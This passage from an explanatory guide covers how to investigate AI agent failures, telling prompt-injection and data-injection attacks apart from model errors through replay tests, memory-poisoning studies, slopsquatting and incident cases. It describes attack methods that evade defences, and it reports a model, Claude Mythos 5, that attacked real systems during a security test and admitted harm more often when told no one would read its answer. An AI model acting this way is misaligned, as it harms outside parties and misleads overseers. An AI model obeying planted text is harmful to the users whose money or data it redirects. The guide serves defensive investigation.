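Shortening the conversation during a long run can also change what the model does next. Anthropic found an example in September 2026, when it examined a run of almost 1,900 actions in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a security test. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which the model acknowledged this had fallen to almost zero by the second time the program shortened the conversation, then jumped to about 40%.

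If no outsider could have written any of the text in the agent's context, an attack through the context is very unlikely. Finding text that an outsider could have written is only weak evidence of an attack, because every genuine invoice and nearly every web page an agent reads also comes from outside the company.

### Did that text cause the departure?

A replay test runs the recorded incident many times with the suspect text present, removed or altered, and compares what the agent does in each case.

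The investigator first restores the run to the point just before the payment call, with the same model version, settings and earlier steps. They replace the payment tool with a substitute that records the call without sending money, then make three versions of the invoice. The first is the original, and the second omits the suspect passage. The third replaces the command to use the number ending in 4477 with a plain statement in the same position, such as "Account for payments: ending 4477". Everything else in the prompt stays the same.

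The results below are constructed for illustration. A wrong payment is one to the account ending in 4477.

| Version of the invoice | Wrong payments | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| Suspect passage removed | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| Number kept as a plain statement, command removed | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |

The interval is needed because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. If *p* is the observed share of wrong payments, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the Wilson interval is

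(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 0 of 20, the Wilson formula gives an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 3.84/23.84, which is about 16%. The simplest textbook formula would give an interval of exactly zero, incorrectly implying that wrong payments are impossible.

Removing the passage almost certainly made a difference, because the first two intervals are far apart. Even if the true rates were 48% and 16%, the least favourable ends of the intervals, removal would have prevented two-thirds of the wrong payments. In the third version, the model still saw the wrong account number but hardly ever used it, so the number alone wasn't enough to cause the wrong payments. The command made the difference, which points to instruction injection and a control-hijacking error.

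If the third version had instead produced 13 wrong payments in 20, the model would have been using the number without a command. That would point to data injection, as in case (c). An intermediate result, such as 6 in 20 (15% to 52%), would be consistent with both explanations, and the investigator should run more trials.

If the error rate is high in all three versions, the passage probably wasn't responsible. Perhaps the invoice's layout leads the model to misread the real number, which would be a corrupted-output error. The result is harder to interpret if the error never appears in any version. If the model misreads that digit once in 200 runs, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing the error in 20 replays. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 380 runs without an error. A company that can't reproduce a wrong payment therefore hasn't shown whether an attack caused it.

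The test must include the original version, even though the outcome of the real run is already known. In the example, the agent paid correctly in 6 of 20 runs with the command still in place. An investigator who removed the passage, ran the agent once and saw a correct payment could easily have seen the same result without removing anything. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this effect in a simulated retailer's back office. They restarted failed runs at a random step, with the agent's action unchanged, and 27.7% then succeeded. They subtract this spontaneous recovery before crediting any correction.

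The wording of the third version also matters. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label, so a number laid out like a company record may influence a model more than the same number in a plain sentence. Testing several phrasings would make the conclusion more reliable. *AgentSentry (2026)* makes similar comparisons while an agent is still running, as a defence against injection.

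A replay test can show that the passage caused the payment, but not who wrote the passage or why. To find that out, the investigator needs the email's history and the identity of the receiving account's owner.

### When the records are incomplete

The most common obstacle is probably a missing log. Many systems record what an agent produced but not what it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined 184 failures from Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. With only the outputs from the Harrow Paper run, an investigator would see a search followed by a payment to the wrong account, but couldn't determine the cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites the same research as finding that full traces improved diagnosis by up to 76.5%.

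Investigators can also overlook logs they already have. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic, that search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further cases of similar severity. An accounts department that finds one altered invoice should likewise search for others, including among payments that went through correctly.

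### When the replay differs from the incident

A developer may have updated the model since the incident. If the new version ignores the hidden command, the original invoice will no longer cause wrong payments, and investigators will learn nothing by comparing it with the edited invoices. Canale and Soulis point out that investigators can keep using the same version of a model whose weights are public, but models behind a company's online service may change over time. For these online models, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the version involved in the incident.

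Even an unchanged model may behave differently from one run to the next. Shah explains that online services can give varying results at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, because rounding varies slightly with how the service groups requests. Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting. He recommends measuring how often a replay reproduces the recorded action instead of assuming it will. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from a chance result or a problem in the environment. Current testing frameworks, they say, give developers little help with replaying runs.

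Live tools may also return different results in a replay than they did during the incident. A mailbox search made today may return a newer invoice, and the owner of a malicious web page may have removed the command. The investigator should therefore give the model the recorded results. Canale and Soulis re-execute every earlier action and check that each result matches the record byte for byte before changing anything. *VERSE* (2026) starts each replay of a coding agent in a fresh copy of the original software environment.

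Recorded tool results cover only the calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent responds to the edited invoice with a new call, such as looking up Harrow Paper's address, someone has to build a simulated tool to answer it. The rest of the run then depends partly on how realistic that tool is. The tool's realism matters little for a payment that comes straight after the suspect text, but much more when the harm comes dozens of steps later. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools.

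### When the model explains itself

A reasoning trace might contain the sentence "The invoice instructs me to use the account ending in 4477." This gives the investigator a passage in the invoice to test, but it doesn't prove that the passage caused the payment. Models don't always write down what influences them, and their explanations can be wrong.

Anthropic relied too heavily on such explanations in its first account of the security-test incidents. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. Anthropic reasoned that the models attacked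 real systems because they believed those systems were simulated, as their reasoning traces repeatedly stated.

In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The new analysis tested whether the diagnosis explained the behavior of Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to that plan and edited the transcript to make it more or less obvious that the internet was real. As the evidence that it was real increased, the share of reasoning traces acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share of runs in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%.

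If belief in a simulation had driven the attacks, weakening that belief should have reduced them. The model did give up its original route to publication when a line in the transcript explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. That diagnosis calls for different training as well as a properly sealed test environment, which would have been the main fix if the model had only been misled.

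Asking the model afterwards has similar weaknesses. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one set of follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. If a company asks its accounts agent why it paid the wrong account, the answer may depend on how the company phrased the question.

Anthropic's edited transcripts have limits too. The researchers didn't replay the whole run, so the model may have been continuing bad behaviour already in the transcript. The edits also couldn't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Anthropic trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more than replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting traces and answers. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, which depend less on how accurately each result was graded. That is a reason to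 compare three versions of an invoice rather than quote a single failure rate.

The position of a passage can also change the result. When researchers added a reminder not to touch systems outside the task, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder came last in the prompt, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. An investigator who moves the suspect passage to the end of the prompt is therefore testing different conditions from those in the incident.

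### When several causes act together

Suppose the agent reads two items in the company's mailbox, the altered invoice and an email announcing that Harrow Paper has changed banks. If it pays the wrong account only when both are present, removing either one eliminates the error, so each appears to be the whole cause.

Shah handles this problem with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the possible causes one at a time, in every order, and averages how much each one changes the result. Suppose the error rate is 70% when both the email and the invoice are present and zero otherwise. The email adds nothing if it comes first and 70 points if it comes second, an average of 35. The invoice also gets 35, so together they account for the full 70. Shah tested the approach on a simulated run in which two of three steps had to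 go wrong together. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third, consistent with how he built the simulation.

The opposite case, in which either text alone is enough to cause the errors, is easier to miss. Removing just one text leaves the error rate at 70%, so a careless investigator would conclude that neither text matters. The Shapley values are again 35 each, so they don't show whether the company needs to remove one text or both. An investigator can show this by testing all four combinations and reporting the error rate for each.

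Long runs can also mislead investigators. If an investigator restarts a run at an early step, the agent makes every later decision again, so even an irrelevant early step may appear to change the outcome. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which making the decision again still measurably changes the outcome, because after that the outcome is settled. The rule locates the decision, but the text that influenced it may have entered the context much earlier.

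### Finding the decisive step automatically

This procedure takes time. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each failed run, and 62.5 hours on all 170. Runs on long tasks can also exceed 100,000 tokens, according to Huo and colleagues, which is a lot of text for a person to read. Several groups have therefore built software to find the decisive step.

Early results were poor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the 2025 experiments on Who&When, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. It warns that even a complete trace can be paired with the wrong explanation.

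Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, first turns tool descriptions, company policies and the run so far into rules it can check. For example, if a tool returned a list of products, the number the agent reports should match the list. The system checks each step against the relevant rules and records every violation with its evidence. A language model then reads the run, usually with that record, a checklist of failure types or both, and chooses the decisive step and the type of failure. The table compares the best AgentRx configuration for each measure with the same model without these aids.

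| Type of task | Median steps per run | Correct step, model alone | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct type, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% |

The high score for cloud-service incidents is largely due to the short runs, which offer few steps to choose from. In the long runs, AgentRx missed the decisive step more often than it found it. It sometimes picked a real problem that came later instead of the original one, a mistake that human investigators should also watch for. In one run, an agent falsely assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based the rest of its plan on that assumption. AgentRx picked a safety block much later in the run as the cause.

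These tests used GPT-5, which newer models now outperform. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) also used older models in *Diagnosing with Insights*. They converted each run into a graph of reasoning and actions, then checked it for errors. Their best configuration found the decisive step in 77.8% of the automatically generated runs in Who&When, but only 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones.

Accuracy figures like these can overstate how well a system works. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step of a run was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. On failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind. Several published systems still clearly outperform that rule on some of the data.

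Canale and Soulis test a model's diagnosis by rerunning the agent instead of comparing the diagnosis with human labels. They gave 13 recent models 62 failed runs and asked each model to choose one step and one replacement action. They restored the run to that step, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over replaying the agent's own action, and the weakest raised it by 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Forcing one strong model to choose the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so always choosing the last step is a poor strategy on this test.

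Individual diagnoses were less stable than these averages. In two runs on the same failures, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time. An investigator using such a tool should run it several times and read the trace if the results disagree.

A successful repair also doesn't identify the cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Changing either step could fix the run. In the Harrow Paper case, replacing the payment call with one to the correct account would repair all three versions, so the test that is best at finding a fix doesn't show whether the cause was a misread digit or a hidden command.

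*VERSE* reports that reading a trace identifies the type of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened, so it re-executes runs to find the step. But the available types may not include the one an incident investigator needs. None of AgentRx's nine categories is for attacks. A model that obeyed a hidden command would probably be classified as failing to follow its instructions or plan, along with agents that failed this way with no attacker involved. To separate those cases, someone still has to find out who could have written the command and run the agent without it.

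## Cases that fall between the two classes

An investigator can reconstruct a run completely and still not know which class it belongs to. In case (c) of the Harrow Paper example, a replay test might show that the forged block of "verified supplier details" caused the wrong payment. Two analysts could accept that result and still classify the case differently, because it meets both definitions.

### Planted text that passes for trusted data

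Choi and colleagues give a precise account of what goes wrong in case (c). They divide an agent's context into instructions (*I*), trusted data (*T*) and untrusted data (*U*). Trusted data is what a tool generates itself, such as the sender's address that an email system attaches to a message. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, such as the body of the message. The attacker can add text, *A*, only to the untrusted data. If M is the model's output for a given context, a successful instruction injection means that

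M(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ M(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*).

The model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In a successful data injection,

M(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ M(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

In these cases, the model behaves almost as if a trusted tool had produced the planted text. The text is in the same place in both attacks, so an investigator can't tell from its location which attack took place. The attacks differ in how the model interpreted the text.

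Data injection works because tools mark the boundaries between fields with punctuation, which an attacker can imitate. A conventional program applies strict rules and treats the imitation as part of the message body, but a model relies on resemblance and may mistake part of the body for a second email from a different sender. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Replacing the usual quotation marks with an unrelated symbol reduced the success rate against GPT-5.2 only from 41.8% to 38.8%.

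Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on commercial products. In one case, a crafted product review led web agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click "Buy Now" when the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews. In another, coding agents ran an outsider's command because a forged comment made it look like a project maintainer's recommendation. In both cases, the agents were still working on the user's task.

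The researchers also measured how often the attack succeeds. They wrote 157 test cases based on seven kinds of tool result, such as emails, calendars and web pages. In each case, a model had to report a value, such as the name of a commenter, or combine several values. Most of the data was in JSON, a common text format for structured records. They then tested a complete agent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, using 108 new data injection attacks and 935 existing instruction injection attacks.

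| Test | Instruction injection succeeded | Data injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Six models reading JSON | Not tested | 31.3% to 43.3% |
| Six models reading web-page data | Not tested | 33.3% to 100% |
| GPT-5.2 agent, no added defence | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| Same agent, various added defences | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 50.0% |

Only one defence stopped every data injection, but with it the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. Each of the other defences let through at least 22.2% of the injections.

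The models date from late 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The comparison may also overstate how well the defences against planted commands work, because those attacks were already public and the models may have learned to recognise them. An investigator shouldn't rule out an attack just because the agent's model is known to ignore planted commands.

### When the user asks the agent to rely on the text

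In a fourth version of the example, case (d), the thief changes the account number in the invoice's normal payment box instead of forging a company record. The model correctly reads the new number as part of a document from outside the company and pays that account. It hasn't mistaken anything for trusted data, so the second formula doesn't apply. A human clerk could easily make the same payment.

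An earlier paper by some of the same researchers has a category that includes case (d). Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, use "data injection" for malicious data that doesn't explicitly tell the agent to do anything. They divide these attacks into two kinds:

* **Unsafe data flow:** untrusted data reaches a tool's arguments or the final answer. For example, a user asks the agent to email a summary of the news, and a malicious article gets a phishing link into the email.
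* **Unsafe control flow:** untrusted data determines what the agent does next. For example, a user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds an attacker's guide that installs malware.

Case (d) is unsafe data flow. Because the two papers use "data injection" differently, an incident report that uses the term should define it.

The installation guide is hard to classify. The user wanted a working program and got malware, which makes it a control-hijacking error, but the user also told the agent to follow the guide's commands. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) calls this delegated authority and excludes it from the attacks his defence is meant to stop, because obeying the text is arguably correct and the failure lies in where the authority came from. Kim and colleagues include it because users can't foresee everything an agent might find.

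Delegated authority is common in at least one benchmark. In 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases that Russinovich used, the user's request delegated authority to retrieved text. When he had software repeatedly rewrite attacks to get past each defence, the attack that worked on the banking tasks was a fake line on a bill, and the line contained no instruction.

### Changing an argument or changing the tool

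Russinovich grades attacks by what they change. The most serious is tool hijack, in which the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, with the attacker's content. In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the right tool, but with the attacker's content in the argument the attacker targeted. He also tracks contamination, in which planted text leaks into some other legitimate call, but never counts it as a compromise. All the fraudulent Harrow Paper payments are parameter manipulation, including case (b), where the invoice contains a command.

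His experiments suggest that tool hijack and parameter manipulation differ in more than severity. He trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a parameter manipulation would succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.53 while the model was reading the planted text and between 0.82 and 0.90 while it was writing the argument. The model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning before adopting the value. An investigator who sees the wrong account number first appear in a reasoning trace could therefore mistake an attack for the model's own error.

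Russinovich's defence, which alters a model's internal activity while the model reads tool results, also worked much better against tool hijack than against parameter manipulation. When he searched for wordings that would get past it, he succeeded on 3 of 18 tool-hijack samples and 13 of 18 parameter-manipulation samples. The most effective wordings read like routine corrections to a value. The samples are few, but they show why it can be hard to tell whether a sentence such as "Our account number is now the one ending in 4477" is a planted command or a planted fact.

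### False web content with no command in it

Planted text can do harm without changing any action. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists and put himself first. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) says Germain based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim by the next day. That speed suggests the claim spread through live web search rather than training, despite Schneier's title, and eWeek describes the experiment as a test of live search.

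Germain's page contained no command, and the chatbots did what their users asked. If someone relied on a page like this and came to harm, the incident would be a corrupted-output error caused by an adversary. Analysts therefore can't assume that all corrupted-output errors are accidents. The hot-dog claim probably harmed nobody, but eWeek says the BBC found similar tactics in information about medical supplements and retirement finances.

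The experiment doesn't show that chatbots will believe any false page. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the fact-checking company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives to popular chatbots and search engines. According to the headline, the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The results probably differ partly because nobody else had written about Germain's championship, so a search would have found nothing to contradict him.

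### Text the agent saves for later

Many agents save notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the outcome of an earlier task. An attack can therefore cause harm weeks later, and an agent may treat planted text as a command on the first day and as a fact later.

Microsoft (2026) found companies promoting themselves by planting instructions in AI assistants' memory. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary, but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Microsoft doesn't show that the prompts harmed anyone, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

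If one of these prompts works, the assistant first obeys a command to save something to its memory. Weeks later, with no command present, it may recommend the company because its memory describes the company as trustworthy. The original command is also hard to recognise in the logs because the button puts it in the user's own message. An investigator who checks only text from tools will miss it.

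*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem with an invoice. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. Either the account number or the instruction could cause harm, depending on what the agent stored and how it uses it. Tuesday's log might contain only the stored details and an ordinary request to pay.

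*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures how both kinds of planted text perform. It tests six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In one, the text explicitly tells the agent to remember something. In another, the text presents a false claim as ordinary information, such as a claim in a network guide that users normally re-enter their passwords at a certain web address. The table's last column is the product of the two before it.

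| Agent | Planted text | Agent stored it | Stored text affected a later session | Both steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw | Fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Hermes | Command | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Hermes | Fact | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |

Hermes stored facts more readily than commands, but the commands were more likely to affect what it did later. Hermes and OpenClaw differ because Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search its memory. Dash and colleagues tested both agents with only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so other models could give different results.

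Newer models are vulnerable too. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one passage in a single tool result and then gave an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna a series of ordinary tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Tuning the passage to each memory system raised this to between 30% and 71%. In a harder test, where the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent never acted on the planted text with one memory system but did so in 45% of runs with another.

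The memory systems sometimes paraphrased the passage or kept only part of it, so an investigator searching for the original wording may not find it. Yang and colleagues also describe an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference could leak every later one.

To find out whether memory caused an action, an investigator can start a new session with the same memory and an empty conversation, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did in *From Storage to Steering*. If the agent still misbehaves, nothing in the earlier conversation can be directly responsible. The investigator should then repeat the test without the suspect entry, in case the agent would have misbehaved anyway. Xu and colleagues made the same comparison on three models from 2025. With a clean or harmless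 memory, the agents never broke the rules under test. With a malicious entry, they used a prohibited tool in at least 97% of trials and called tools in a forbidden order in 53% to 69%. The researchers planted these entries through prompts to the agent, so the results are little help in estimating how often an outsider could plant one through a web page or an email.

### An invented name that an attacker registers

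An attacker can also exploit a model's error without planting any text for it to read. Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, and models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. Anyone can register most unused names, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it. This is called slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 coding answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned in those answers didn't exist. In 2024 the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

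Attackers seem to have registered few of these invented package names so far. Of 2,282 names, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware in the past. He didn't test agents that can look up a package before installing it, and such agents might avoid many of these errors.

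If an agent installs such a package, the incident is a corrupted-output error under the two definitions, because nothing the agent read made it choose that name. It may look like a hijacking because an outsider's code is now running on the company's computer. The investigator should check whether the name appeared in the context before the model first wrote it. If it did, perhaps on a web page recommending the package, someone may have planted it. The investigator should also confirm that the model invented the name. Earlier versions of Churilov's study overcounted invented names, partly because the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it.

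### One agent's mistake, another agent's instruction

Companies sometimes divide a job between agents. Suppose one agent misreads the last digit of the account number on Harrow Paper's invoice and sends a second agent the message "Pay £8,400 to the account ending in 4477." The second agent's job is to make the payments the first one requests, and it makes this one exactly as requested.

When one agent misreads a digit and passes it to a second agent, the message can lead the second agent to make a payment the user didn't intend. This meets the definition of a control-hijacking error even though nobody attacked either agent, because the definition doesn't mention an attacker. If a single agent did the whole job, the same misread digit would be just a corrupted-output error, so the class depends on how the company divided the work.

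An attack can also spread from one agent to another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes cross-agent injection, in which a compromised agent puts instructions into messages that other agents read. The second agent's log could look the same whether the message came from an attack or an error, so the investigator has to trace the message back through the first agent's log to the text or error that produced it.

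### Recording source and effect

These cases are hard to classify because a single label has to cover both where the error came from and what it changed. An analyst could record the two separately.

The *source* is the model's own error, planted text that the agent took as fact, or planted text that it took as a command. The second value covers the forged record in case (c) and the altered number in case (d). The analyst should trace the source back as far as the records allow, including through other agents. The *effect* is a change in text only, in a tool's arguments, or in the choice of tool. Choice of tool includes the order of tool calls and whether the agent makes a call.

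| Source | Text only | A tool's arguments | Choice of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own error | Agent misreads a digit in a note to an employee | (a) Agent misreads a digit in the payment | Agent splits the bill instead of asking for approval |
| Planted text taken as fact | Agent repeats a forged account number in a note | (c) Forged field or (d) altered number changes the account | Forged approval record leads the agent to skip asking a person |
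| Planted text taken as a command | Hidden command makes the agent praise the supplier in a note | (b) Hidden command changes the account | Hidden command makes the agent forward the mailbox |

The hot-dog article belongs with planted facts that change only text, and the invented package name belongs with the model's own errors in a tool's arguments. Text saved to memory should get two entries, one for the session that stored it and one for the session that did the harm. If one of the promotional prompts worked, the first entry would be a planted command that changed the choice of tool, because the prompt made the assistant save something. The second would be a planted fact that changed the text of a recommendation.

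*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a similar list of what a planted instruction can influence: which tool a model selects, which argument values it passes, and how it interprets earlier results. The grid leaves out interpretation because a changed interpretation does harm only through a later answer or action, which the analyst can see in the log.

The effect field doesn't measure severity. The agent that clicked "Buy Now" used the expected tool with the wrong argument. A biased recommendation changes only text, but it could influence a contract worth millions. The grid also puts accidental slips and deliberate workarounds in the same row. Splitting a bill to avoid an approval limit is more worrying than misreading a digit, so the analyst should note in the description whether the agent bypassed a control.

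### Would analysts agree less often?

More categories usually give analysts more ways to disagree, which is partly why Cisco merged two of its categories. The grid replaces two classes with nine cells, and two analysts choose the same cell only if they agree on both the source and the effect. If they agreed on the source in 80% of incidents and on the effect in 95%, and the disagreements were independent, they would choose the same cell in 76%.

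But analysts fill in the two fields with facts, whereas to choose a single label they must also decide which fact matters more. In case (c), both analysts could record that the agent took planted text as fact and that this changed a tool's argument. They disagreed only when they had to choose between corrupted output and hijacking. Analysts should find it especially easy to agree on the effect, because they can identify it by comparing the tool calls with the user's task. *DefenseComposer* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing defences, separately recording whether the attack met its exact goal, whether the agent completed the user's task, and which tool calls could change something outside the agent. This also captures attacks that only partly succeed.

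Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the cause. In Choi and colleagues' tests, an automated reviewer flagged 14 of the 108 data injection attacks as needing a person's attention. It identified the planted data as the cause in only one of them and gave unrelated reasons for the other 13. The reviewer was right to flag all 14, but an investigator who followed its explanations would usually have looked in the wrong place.

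Analysts will find it harder to agree on the source, especially when planted text reads like a routine correction. If a replay test can't show whether the agent took the text as a fact or a command, the analyst should record "planted text, form unclear" rather than guess. If the invoice or the logs are missing, the analyst should list the source as "not established", though the effect may still be clear from the bank's record.

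A company could test the grid on its own past incidents by having two analysts independently classify each incident, first with the two classes and then with the grid. It should correct the agreement rates for chance before comparing them, because two people guessing at random would agree half the time with two classes but only about 11% of the time with nine cells.

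## Documented incidents, sorted

Companies rarely publish an agent's logs, so outsiders usually have to classify incidents from news reports, legal rulings and security advisories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 such incidents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

### What the registry counts

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, academic papers and press reports. They found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, as does a bug that harmed nobody.

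Kumar and colleagues recorded separately how each event became public, what part the AI system played, and whether there was *realised harm*, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. If researchers only showed that an attack was possible, the event counts as a *demonstrated capability*, even if they used a live product. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all of them. The second could see the first's choices, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues marked the AI system's role as debatable in 113 records.

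| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw or threat | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

An agent acted in 380 of the records, and 124 of those (33%) involved realised harm. In another 36, a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those (86%) involved realised harm. The AI system was the target in 69 records, of which 29 involved realised harm. The remaining two records only show a system producing a response, and neither involved realised harm.

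These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody reports how many times agents ran without trouble. People seldom publicise accidents that did no damage, whereas security researchers regularly publish flaws that nobody has exploited. The 86% figure also doesn't show that following an agent's advice is riskier than letting the agent act, because bad advice that everyone ignored would rarely reach a public database.

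The results also depend heavily on who published the records. Generative AI systems acted in 336 records, of which 81 (24%) involved realised harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Removing that site's records raises the share with realised harm to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The figures on autonomy are easy to misread for the same reason. Among those 336 records, harm was realised in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems, but the fully autonomous group contained far more real-world attacks and accidents and far fewer research findings. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

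The researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge this as a conflict of interest in choosing and coding the records. This is another reason not to use the registry to estimate how dangerous agents are, which the researchers also advise against. The registry is more useful for finding cases and for checking whether a test covers the kinds of failure that occur.

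The seven cases below use the grid of source, or where the error came from, and effect, or what it changed.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

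The evidence of reliance is unusually good. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply, and an Air Canada representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. A corrupted-output error has much the same elements, though its definition doesn't require negligence or that the reliance be reasonable.

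The chatbot's reply also linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the website to trust. An analyst should likewise not rule out that a user relied on a wrong answer just because the correct information was one click away.

The Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer is a corrupted-output error that affected only text, but its source is not established. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. If an employee wrote the reply in advance, no language model made a mistake. The ruling is good evidence about who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer, but it doesn't show that a model hallucinated.

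### Advice from Meta's internal agent

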